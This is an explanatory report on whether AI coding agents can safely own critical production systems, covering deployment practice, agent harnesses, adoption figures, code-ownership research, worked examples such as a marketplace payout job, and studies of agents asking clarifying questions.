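# Whether AI coding agents can own critical production systems, and what an owner must know

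## Production systems and coding agents

A production system is software that users or other systems currently rely on, as opposed to a copy kept for development or testing. Examples include a bank's payment service and the program that decides which shelf a warehouse refills next. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit code, run commands and report a request as done.

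Most work with coding agents consists of single requests, such as fixing a bug or adding a field to a form. But agents now write most of the new code at a few large technology companies, and some agents have begun to respond to faults in live services. This has raised the question of whether a company could give an agent ownership of a system such as its payment service, meaning open-ended responsibility for changing it and keeping it running. The answer depends partly on how changes reach users and partly on how agents work.

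### How a change reaches users

Suppose a clinic runs a service that texts patients a reminder 24 hours before each appointment, and the front desk asks for 48 hours instead. (The clinic is invented. The steps are the ones that larger software teams follow in some form.)

The request arrives as a ticket, a short description in a tracking tool. An engineer finds the line of code that contains the number and edits it in her own copy of the codebase. Automated tests, which are small programs, then run the code with known inputs and compare the results with what somebody earlier recorded as correct. One test might create an appointment for Friday noon and check that the reminder goes out on Wednesday noon. However, a patient who books 30 hours ahead, and who got a text under the old rule, may now get nothing because the new sending time has already passed when she books. Engineers call this a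 regression, behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. The tests will all still pass if nobody wrote one for short-notice bookings.

Next, the engineer submits her edit for review (as a pull request at most companies, or a changelist, or CL, at Google), and a colleague reads it before it is added ("merged") to the shared code. According to OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for companies that adopt coding agents, developers spend two to five hours a week on reviews on average, and teams often have to choose between a deep review and a quick one that lets bugs through.

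The merged change then goes to staging, a test copy of the system with its own database, which should contain no real phone numbers. Staging reveals faults that appear only when all the parts run together. But it has less traffic and tidier data than the real system, so careful teams also release gradually, which engineers call canarying. The new version might first serve one clinic out of forty while the others stay on the old one.

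Meanwhile they monitor the service's errors, response times and messages sent per hour, with an automatic alert if a number leaves its usual range. An alert would go off within minutes if all the reminders stopped, but it might not if three patients in a hundred stopped getting theirs.

The usual first remedy for a faulty release is rollback, which means putting the previous version back into service. Rollback is quick, but it can't unsend a text message or recover records that the faulty version overwrote. Returning to the previous version can also be unsafe, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE*, their account of how Google uses AI to run its services. If dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, rolling back also removes the bug fixes and security patches among them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as agents speed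 up the flow of changes. They recommend relying more on feature flags, which are settings that switch off one piece of new code and leave the rest alone, and on fast patches that repair the fault without going back.

The rest of this report often uses three terms from operations. An incident is a disruption of a live service that needs immediate attention. The first aim is to stop the harm to users, and the full explanation can wait. On-call duty is assigned by rota, and whoever is on call receives the alert, at any hour, and has to act on it. Site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google began over two decades ago, applies software engineering methods to running services. Site reliability engineers set a reliability target for a service, automate routine work, and slow down changes when they threaten the target.

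Google already uses an agent for part of this duty. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, which acts as first responder to alerts. It proposes remedies for a person to approve when critical operations are involved, but handles minor incidents without approval.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can't open files or run commands by itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does that for it.

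When an agent receives the clinic's ticket, the harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, the ticket, and a list of tools with a description of how to call each one. The model outputs a tool call, perhaps a search of the codebase for "reminder". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then processes the whole text again and outputs another call, which might open a file, replace a line, or run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text, and the model's next call may attempt a repair. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of a tool call.

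So "done" is initially the model's own judgment, and how far anyone should trust it depends on the checks that ran beforehand. OpenAI counts direct access to compilers (programs that translate code into runnable form) and test runners among the main advances over earlier coding assistants, because people can verify the output of a test run. That is right for whatever the tests cover, but the clinic's tests don't cover enough, and an agent would get the same passing results as the engineer.

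Everything in the loop has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Windows have become very large, but a company's code, logs and old correspondence are larger still, so an agent works from the parts it has looked up. In a long session, even those parts fill the window. The harness may then replace the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI says long windows and compaction let a model follow a feature from proposal to deployment with the earlier design choices still in view. That depends on the summary keeping the right details. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the engineers behind AI Operator, are more cautious and use as little text as they can at each step, because the model may otherwise lose the context or make things up over a long investigation.

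The text in the window does not carry over to the next session, and an afternoon of work on the clinic's code does not change the model's parameters (the numbers that training fixed). What the agent learned survives in the edited code, the message attached to the change, the ticket, and any notes somebody saved. An engineer who finds out in October that the evening clinic takes short-notice bookings will probably still know it in March, while an agent will have that fact in March if it opens a file that contains it.

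Teams therefore write instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which sits alongside the code and which the harness adds to the text at the start of each session. OpenAI recommends using it to set out how to run the tests, how much of the code they should cover and when to update the documentation, and suggests a second file, PLAN.md, for the steps of a longer job. These files carry over only what someone thought to write down, and they stay accurate only while someone keeps them up to date. OpenAI acknowledges in the same guide that critical knowledge often sits with individuals and that existing documents "quickly go stale".

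The model has no permissions of its own. The harness runs commands under an account, and a command can do whatever that account can do. The account usually belongs to the person or program that started the agent. If the engineer's login can delete the clinic's live database, so can a command from an agent she started, unless the harness requires her approval or a rule blocks the command. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this a severe reliability risk and worry that one errant prompt could bring down Google's serving infrastructure worldwide. They want every agent to have an identity separate from any human's, with access granted on demand and limited to what the job requires.

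### How far use has gone

The steepest published increases come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the code merged at the company rose from low single digits, in percentage terms, before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. According to the newest figure, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026. The average volume of code per engineer per day from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

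There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" (it could be a line or a whole set of changes) or disclose how much of the code reaches production without a person reworking it. No third party has verified the internal data, and Anthropic is also advertising its own product. The figure may still be right, and Claude's share of the code is almost certainly rising, but 80% of merged code and 90% of contributions may not be comparable measures.

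Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had lost interest in the measure because, he said, AI was involved in nearly everything the company ships. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that he instead cited a change in engineers' output. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its latest AI system for coding, they submitted 30% more changelists and rolled back a third fewer.

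Rollbacks are a better measure than lines of code because they are closer to what users experience. But four weeks is a short time, and Pichai gave no comparison with teams that didn't use Argon. Rollbacks can also fall without any drop in faults, if Google's engineers follow their own SREs' advice and switch off a flag or ship a patch where they once would have reverted to an earlier version. On its third-quarter earnings call, Alphabet claimed 35% more code with 30% fewer errors across the Chrome, Ads and Search teams. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports this claim second-hand and doesn't define an error.

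Figures from elsewhere are lower and older. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025. It also cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions in US code on GitHub, the largest public host of code. Anthropic reports, in an analysis of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

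Nearly all these numbers measure the edit, which was only one step in the clinic's change, and the later steps haven't kept up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using the differences in timing to separate the tools' effect from other trends. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the bottleneck was review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The pattern is similar at Anthropic, the company with the highest reported share. Agents there worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, yet they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, approve or decide something.

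METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes an often-cited figure called a task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's guide gives it as 2 hours and 17 minutes for the leading models of August 2025. The guide describes this as "continuous work" by the model, which could mislead readers, because the figure is the time a person would need. It is also long out of date. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. The horizon doesn't measure care for a system over months, because each task is separate. The agent gets a description, does the work and receives a score, and nobody checks months later what else the change broke.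 A 50% success rate on separate tasks, however long, also doesn't show how an agent would perform over a series of changes in which every mistake stays in the system and later changes build on it.

The request for 48 hours' notice is a small task, and a current agent would very likely make the edit, pass the tests and report success. But the ticket doesn't mention the patient who booked 30 hours ahead. Usually someone else would think of her, or at least take the call when she misses her appointment. OpenAI has a commercial interest in claiming more for its agents, yet it still tells customers that "true ownership of code" rests with engineers. What changes when a company makes an agent responsible for the whole system instead of a single task?

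## What it means to own a production system

An agent that takes the clinic's 48-hour ticket is finished when the tests pass, but the engineer who owns the reminder service has an open-ended responsibility for it. Ownership of a production system consists of authority, a standing duty, knowledge and accountability.

Authority is the right to change the system and to decide what other people may change in it. It is different from access, which is only the ability to make changes. Dozens of people at a company may have logins that let them alter the payment service, but most of them are not allowed to do so.

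An owner has to keep the system serving its purpose, and much of that work never appears in a ticket. Somebody has to notice that the disk will be full by March, renew a security certificate before it expires, and ask the evening clinic whether its patients are receiving their text messages.

Contextual knowledge is what an owner knows beyond the request and the code: what the system is for, who depends on it, why it is built the way it is, what a change may break, and what state it is in now. An owner needs this knowledge to judge requests and will sometimes refuse one.

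Accountability means being the party who has to explain what happened, bear the consequences and put things right.

A manager can hand over authority, duty and accountability in a single email, but the new owner has to build her own knowledge of the system. That may take months, and sometimes nobody who has that knowledge is left to teach her.

The owner can also be a team. *Theory building in software engineering* (2024) classifies teams partly by how far their members share responsibility for monitoring and incidents. Survey results differ on how common shared code ownership is. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023), about half of 109 experienced developers in one survey practised it, while in a Finnish survey of 408 people it was the least used of 16 practices. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka distinguish collective ownership,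 where a group changes the code and takes responsibility for it, from non-ownership, where many people change the code and nobody takes responsibility for it. The two can look alike in the records because both show many people changing the code.

### What ownership is not

Greiler and colleagues start from legal property, where ownership determines a person's rights and duties toward an object. A company may hold the copyright in its payment service, but that doesn't determine who repairs the service when it fails. The engineer who owns the service in the operational sense can't sell it, and she stops owning it when she changes jobs.

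A task is complete when the work passes the check attached to the request, so an agent could complete a hundred tasks on a system without being responsible for it. On-call duty is closer to ownership, but it ends with the shift.

People most often confuse ownership with authorship. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the link between the two as partly an illusion even before AI, since most systems contained libraries and copied code that nobody on the team had written. It proposes an idea of ownership closer to stewardship, in which an engineer owns a system if she understands how it behaves, monitors its health, responds when it breaks and improves its architecture over time.

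### What research on code ownership measured

Most research on code ownership has measured authorship, because companies record who made each change but not who took responsibility for it. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, which each consist of thousands of binaries (compiled program files). They defined ownership of a binary as the share of its commits (recorded code changes) made by its most active contributor. Anyone who made less than 5% of the commits was a minor contributor. They then compared these measures with the failures in each binary before and after release.

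Wilson (2011) reproduces the main results in a review also titled *Don't Touch My Code!*. The figures are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value near 1 in the top row means that ranking the binaries by number of minor contributors gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of failures.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
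|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share of commits | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the binary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The correlations in the last column are weak partly because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures after release when Bird and colleagues did the analysis. The −0.02 is not statistically significant. Large binaries attract more contributors and also contain more bugs, which could explain some of the other correlations. But after they controlled for the known factors in software quality, binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures. Bird and colleagues recommended that minor contributors talk to an experienced developer before making changes, and that their changes be reviewed more closely.

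None of this shows that a stronger owner would have prevented the failures. Faulty code may attract many contributors because it needs fixing. Greiler and colleagues, who repeated the study on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, excluded bug fixes from their commit counts and got very similar results when they included them. That makes this explanation less likely, but a third factor could still be responsible, such as a badly designed file that several teams need to edit.

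Greiler and colleagues found that files in which nobody had made half the commits had six times as many bugs, on average, as files with a strong owner. But their statistical models, which used only ownership measures, detected a median of only 38% of the files with bugs.

The results from open source are weaker. *Governing the Commons* (2024) recounts a 2015 study of seven projects by Foucault and colleagues, which found that ownership mattered little compared with a module's size and its number of recent changes. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) did find a relationship between the two in Eclipse and Firefox as well as in Vista, though its strength varied. *Code Ownership* (2024) lists studies on both sides and suggests that they may conflict because some researchers count commits and others count lines.

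Greiler and colleagues also interviewed six engineers at Office, which discourages strong ownership. People there work on many files, but an expert in the area hears about each change and approves it. The engineers worried about files that unexpectedly had many contributors, but not about files they already knew had many. Six interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest that it matters more for someone to know about the changes than for one person to write them.

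Commit counts give odd results for agents. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects from December 2024 to July 2025. When a later pull request fixed a fault in an agent's change, the same agent had opened that later request 69.6% of the time, and the paper describes the agent as the new "operational owner". But "the same agent" means the same product. If one developer's Copilot session introduces a bug and another developer tells Copilot to fix it two weeks later, the study counts that as Copilot fixing its own work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues limit their claim to who wrote the fix. The study didn't measure who noticed the fault and decided that it needed fixing, which is the owner's job.

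The same study found that 3.7% of the agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human changes in the same projects, an odds ratio of 1.62. Those agents are more than a year old, and the pooled figures hide differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents differ more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

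### Running what you build

At Amazon, owning a service includes operating it. Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, told ACM Queue in 2006 that each service has a team with complete responsibility for it, from working out what it should do to operating it. He summarised this as "You build it, you run it." Barr's post on Amazon's blog describes a new developer, who may get a pager and a link to the on-call schedule on her first day. She quickly learns the servers' names and what can go wrong with them. Before long she fixes a fault and realises that a change or two to the code would stop it from waking her again.

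Vogels said the practice had greatly improved the quality of Amazon's services. He was an executive describing his own company and gave no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because the person who suffers from a fault can also remove its cause. An agent doesn't lose sleep when a system fails, so a company that put one on call would need another way to get preventive work done.

### Four hard cases

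A contractor hired only to upgrade a database doesn't own the system, even if she has full access and knows it better than any employee. Her duty ends with the upgrade, she has no authority to turn down a new feature, and the company can't call her when the service fails later. An outside firm could be the owner if it had a five-year contract to run the service, had the right to refuse risky changes, and faced penalties for outages.

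An autoscaler is a program that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. It acts without approval, often on critical systems, yet nobody thinks of it as an owner. If a faulty app sends the same request a thousand times a second, the autoscaler adds servers to handle the load, whereas an owner would ask where the traffic was coming from. So a program can have a good deal of autonomy without owning anything. The autoscaler also suggests that software can act on a live system without contextual knowledge. It has none, and it works well because people have limited what it can do.

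An engineer who covers another team's pager for a weekend may restart the service or roll it back, and she will have to explain herself if she ignores an alert. Her duty is to keep the service running until the team returns on Monday. She should not redesign the database, even if her design would be better. Google's AI Operator, the first responder to alerts, has a job much like hers, so its successes are only weak evidence of how well it would make the decisions left to the team that owns the service.

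The hardest case is a service whose authors have all left. Suppose the company has assigned it to a new team, which now has the authority, the duty and the accountability. Much of the knowledge is gone, because developers build detailed mental models of their code but rarely record them, as Greiler and colleagues note from earlier research. *Our vision for better code ownership*, by Sourcegraph, which sells code search tools, distinguishes who is accountable for code from who knows about it. It also notes that commit history is of limited help when the people named in it have gone. In this case the company can identify who is accountable for the service but not who knows about it. I think the team owns the service but isn't yet equipped to own it safely.

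Agents could make this case much more common. juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* compares the end of every agent session to a colleague leaving the company.

### A ticket for the payout job

Suppose an online marketplace pays its sellers every night. A program called the payout job works through a list of 12,000 payments and sends the bank an instruction for each. About 400 times a night, no reply arrives in time, so the job waits 30 seconds and sends the same instruction again before moving on to the next seller. The waits add up to three hours and twenty minutes, and some sellers don't have their money by breakfast. A product manager files a ticket: "Payout job too slow. Remove the 30-second delay before retries."

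In about half of those 400 cases, the bank received the first instruction but its reply was lost. Each instruction carries a reference number so that the bank can discard repeats. But this bank updates its list of known reference numbers only every 20 seconds, so it treats a repeat that arrives before the next update as a new payment. An engineer discovered this three years ago, after some sellers were paid twice, and added the 30-second delay. She has since left. The code has no comment explaining the delay, and her commit message reads "fix retries".

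An agent that takes the ticket finds one line to delete. The tests use a simulated bank that recognises repeats at once, so they still pass without the delay. The bank's own test environment, which the marketplace uses in staging, doesn't have the fault either. The change meets every written requirement, and the agent reports it as done.

That night the job finishes more than three hours earlier, and about 200 sellers are paid twice. No alert goes off because the bank accepted every instruction. A gradual release to one seller in forty would have produced about five double payments, which people might have taken even longer to notice. Rolling back the change restores the delay but doesn't recover the extra payments.

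An owner would probably start with the purpose of the job, which is to pay each seller once, by morning. The job only needs to be fast enough to meet that deadline, so she would ask the product manager what time the sellers need their money. She would also think about who else depends on the job. The finance team may compare the payments with the bank's statement at seven, and customer support will take the calls if something goes wrong.

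An owner would also ask why somebody chose a 30-second delay and what happened before that. The reason isn't in the code, but someone in finance may remember the month of the double payments. The owner would then ask what removing the delay could break, whether anyone would notice, and whether the marketplace could undo the damage, since it is hard to recover money from sellers who have already spent it.

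She would also check the live state. The bank may have repaired its fault last year, which would make the delay useless and the product manager right. Or today may be the last day of the month, with three times the usual number of payments and a run already half finished.

She might well refuse the request and still give the product manager what he wants. If the job sets unanswered payments aside and continues with the other sellers, the waits no longer delay anyone else, and the 30-second delay can stay. She would also do things nobody asked for, such as writing the reason next to the delay, adding a test in which the simulated bank makes the same mistake, and pressing the real bank to fix it.

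Nobody could tell from the ticket, the code or the tests whether the delay is necessary. A careful agent might find the pause suspicious and ask about it, and plenty of human engineers would delete the line.

### The argument against agent ownership

The case against making agents owners generalises from examples like this:

1. Safe ownership of a critical system requires contextual knowledge, unless something else can do the same work.
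2. Present agents lack that knowledge or don't use it reliably.
3. Nothing else now available does the same work.
4. So present agents should not own critical systems.

Someone who denies premise 1 can argue that human owners already run critical systems that nobody fully understands, so perhaps ownership doesn't require so much knowledge. Sourcegraph's *On owning a codebase* reports a conversation with an executive at a large health insurer, whose claims go through a decision tree of more than 160 stages. Programmers wrote it in COBOL decades ago, and the insurer can't keep its maintenance team staffed. A defender of the premise would reply that such systems keep running partly because people are afraid to change them, and that the missing knowledge causes problems when somebody does.

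People who reject premise 2 usually argue that companies can supply the missing context. Atlassian says that without it "every day is day one for a coding agent", and sells a product meant to give agents architectural decisions and other information from across the company, as well as code. Sourcegraph claims that one common way of supplying context, writing overviews in files like AGENTS.md, has little effect because agents search the code themselves anyway. Both companies sell solutions to the problem they describe, so their claims need independent evidence. Supplying context also addresses only half of premise 2. Even if the agent has access to the bank's old email about reference numbers, it still has to look for the email when all it has is a ticket about speed, and then act on what it finds.

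I think denying premise 3 is the most interesting response. On this view, reliable verification can replace understanding, so nobody needs to know why the delay exists if the company would catch and contain the damage from removing it. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* comes close to this position. It argues that because AI now produces code faster than people can reason about it, safety has to come from the surrounding system: monitoring, limits on how much damage one mistake can do, automatic recovery, and test environments that replay what real users did. The essay doesn't rely on tests alone, because a model that writes both the code and the tests may build the same wrong assumption into both. It still expects an engineer to understand how the system behaves, but no longer to know the code.

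Suppose that every minute during the payout job, the marketplace compared the bank's record with what it owed each seller, and stopped the job at the first mismatch. That check would limit the double payments to a handful, and whoever wrote it would need to know only that each seller should receive one payment, even if they had never heard of the bank's slow list. So a good check can replace knowledge of a system's history, but somebody still has to know the system's purpose to write the check. A defender of premise 3 has to show that critical systems depend on too much knowledge that no such check can capture, or that companies don't have the checks they would need.

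Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only critical systems and present agents, and it allows agents to do a great deal of work on systems that somebody else owns. It also doesn't address accountability, since an agent with perfect knowledge might still be unable to answer for its mistakes. Whether an agent is a "safe" owner also depends on the human alternative. Human owners delete necessary delays too, and if the payout job's only human owner is a team that has never read the code, an agent has a much lower standard to meet.

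## What the system is for and who depends on it

Only someone who knew that the payout job is meant to pay each seller once could have written a check for double payments. A system's purpose is the result people want from it. It is easy to confuse with the specifications, tests and requests that teams write. A specification describes how the system should behave, and tests check some of that behaviour on chosen inputs. A request asks for one change, and its author often writes it in a minute or two with a single problem in mind.

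A system's purpose can differ from what its specification requires and what its tests check. In an invented example, a school has a program that texts parents when their child is absent, so that they find out quickly if the child isn't where they think. The specification was written when teachers took the register only in the morning, and it requires the program to text the parents of every absent child by 9:30. The tests mark an imaginary pupil absent at nine o'clock and check that a text goes out. The school has since added a second register after lunch, which runs through the same program.

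Parents now complain about duplicates, because the program sends another text whenever a teacher corrects the register. The school office files a ticket: "Send at most one absence text per child per day." A coding agent adds a rule that blocks every text after the first. The change satisfies the ticket and the specification, and the tests pass. A month later, a boy misses the morning register because his bus is late, and his mother gets a text. He arrives at ten but walks out at lunchtime. The afternoon teacher marks him absent, and the program blocks the text because his mother has already had one that day.

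An owner who kept the program's purpose in mind would have limited the texts to one per absence, which would also have stopped the duplicates. She might also have noticed that the specification no longer described how the school used the program.

Agents often write the tests as well as the code, and many of these tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classified 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files by whether they contained an explicit check of the result (an oracle). The check was weak or missing in 80.2% of them. A test without one can pass as long as the program doesn't crash. Some changes to a test file, such as new sample data, don't need a check, so 80.2% isn't the share of bad tests. The classifier's labels also differed from human labels in about one case in eight. But in newly created test files, where a check would normally belong, the share with strong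 checks ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Researchers can use open-source projects to measure the gap between code that passes the tests and code that satisfies someone who knows the system. The maintainers of these projects do much of what an owner does, because they decide which changes to merge and have to deal with the results.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. Its code passed the project developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't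 implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing pull request mergeable. The original tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent had still done a good part of the work.

The reviewers in that study were not maintainers, and 15 pull requests is a small sample. METR (2026) therefore recruited four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for 500 real issues from Python projects. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from a model.

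The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches that had passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the tests. METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

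The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The last reason is relevant to the system's purpose because the maintainers depend on the code too. Users never see it, but maintainers have to read and change it for years. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so newer models may have fewer patches rejected for this reason.

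These results probably make agents look worse than they are today. The models are at least a year old, and each had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The comparison shows that the tests left out much of what maintainers wanted, but it can't show how often a current agent with a reviewer would fail to provide it.

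Maintainers also merge changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents had written for performance problems. At the main workload, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Most of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that the problem was fixed. A merge shows that a knowledgeable person was satisfied, which is better evidence than a passing test but doesn't prove that the change achieved its purpose.

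### Who depends on a system

Parents are the obvious users of the school's program, but other people need it for other things. The attendance officer exports the log every Friday and counts the texts sent to find pupils who are often away. The technician who runs the program checks the number of texts each morning, because a sudden drop means something has failed. Two years from now, an auditor may ask for proof that the school informed a particular family on a particular day.

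The new rule affects all of them. The officer's count no longer includes afternoon absences if the child was also absent in the morning. The technician sees fewer texts and may spend an hour looking for a fault. The auditor finds no record of a warning because the school never sent one.

Nobody designed the log as a count of absences, but the officer found that it worked as one and built a spreadsheet on it. Software engineers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. The law is that with enough users, each observable behaviour of a system will have somebody relying on it, whatever the documentation promises. Observable behaviour includes the order in which results arrive, the wording of an error message, how long a reply takes, and even bugs, since people write workarounds that stop working when someone fixes the bug. The designers of the programming language Go deliberately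 varied the order in which programs read through one common data structure, so that nobody could rely on it.

An agent that searches the school's codebase will find most of the programs there that read the log, but it won't find the officer's spreadsheet, which is on her laptop. In a larger organisation, the search may also miss code that other teams keep in separate repositories, and it can't reach customers' programs, which run at companies whose code nobody else can search. Even when the search finds a program, it may not reveal which feature of the log that program needs. For example, a program might work only because the newest entry comes first, even though that assumption isn't written anywhere in its code. Some dependants are people with habits, such as a receptionist who starts phoning families if she hasn't seen any texts go out by 9:40.

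An agent could also read records of who has accessed the log. Those records would narrow the gap, but they would not show the auditor, who comes once every two years.

Agents sometimes make unannounced changes to behaviour that others may rely on. A performance fix should normally make a program faster without changing what it does. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that additional tests exposed an unmentioned change in behaviour in 14 of the 30 merged fixes. Many of these changes may have been harmless, but the descriptions gave no warning to people who relied on the old behaviour or had to approve the fix.

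An owner who protected everything people rely on could never change the system, so she has to weigh how badly a change would affect each person and how easily they could adapt. A missing text matters more than a duplicate, which only annoys a parent, because it can leave a child unaccounted for. The attendance officer could count something else with a week's notice. But the owner has no right to trade the school's duty to keep records against convenience, and she would ask whoever is responsible for compliance what that duty requires. Other conflicts are for somebody else to decide, such as the head teacher when two separated parents disagree about who should get the texts.

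The owner therefore consults more people than those who filed the ticket. The office staff who take parents' calls probably know what the complaints are about, and the technician knows what the numbers normally look like. If the owner suspects there are dependants she can't identify, she can announce the change in advance, or run the old and new versions side by side and compare them. She can also run what engineers call a scream test, which means switching off the old behaviour for an hour to see who complains. This is a reasonable way to find the users of an export, but a terrible way to find the people who rely on absence texts.

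An agent could draft the announcement or compare the two versions, but it would first have to realise that a ticket about duplicate texts also involves other people.

### What agents do with an incomplete request

Incomplete requests are common. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have worked out 52% from the project itself. For the other 48%, it would have had to ask, or show the user something and wait for a reaction.

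Several experiments have tested whether agents notice such gaps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave the full text to a simulated user the agents could question. The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it. When the prompt required questions, every model did better than with the shortened issue alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues.

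Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately measured whether agents notice missing information by giving each one either a full or a shortened issue and letting it decide whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't ask any on 44% of the shortened issues when the prompt merely allowed questions, and on 18% when the prompt called them critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. The most useful questions were specific and concerned the behaviour the user wanted. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per issue. Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know.

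Asking one round of questions at the start is easier than most real work, where missing information may become apparent only halfway through. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had experts remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. On the software tasks, four leading models of early 2026 resolved between 24% and 36% of the gaps and mostly made confident assumptions about the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69.1% of the software tasks when given full information and 9.4% when it had to decide what to ask.

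The second figure makes the agents look worse than the first percentages do, because an agent failed a task if it left even one gap open. The experiment also supports looking before asking. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had only the task description.

Newer models seem to ask questions more often, though the evidence comes from agents that operate websites and applications rather than write code. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases on information-finding tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. When runs of the same task were compared, four models did better with a question and five did worse. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024,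 and the agent failed each time. It passed when it got the original request and asked nothing.

That failure points to a weakness in most clarification experiments, which assume that the user knows the answer. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't. In their running example, which resembles the payout job, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for automatic retries without realising that the first attempt has usually already charged the customer. Each task has five requirements, of which the request covers at most two. An agent can discover all five by reading the code or the records, or by running the program.

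Eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when they received all five requirements in writing. When they received only the user's partial request, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though the prompt told them to treat the request as evidence and investigate the project. An agent had to meet all five requirements to succeed, so the drop again makes it look as if the agents missed more requirements than they did. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the best performer with the partial request, succeeded on 28% of the tasks but met 69% of the individual requirements. The experiment didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

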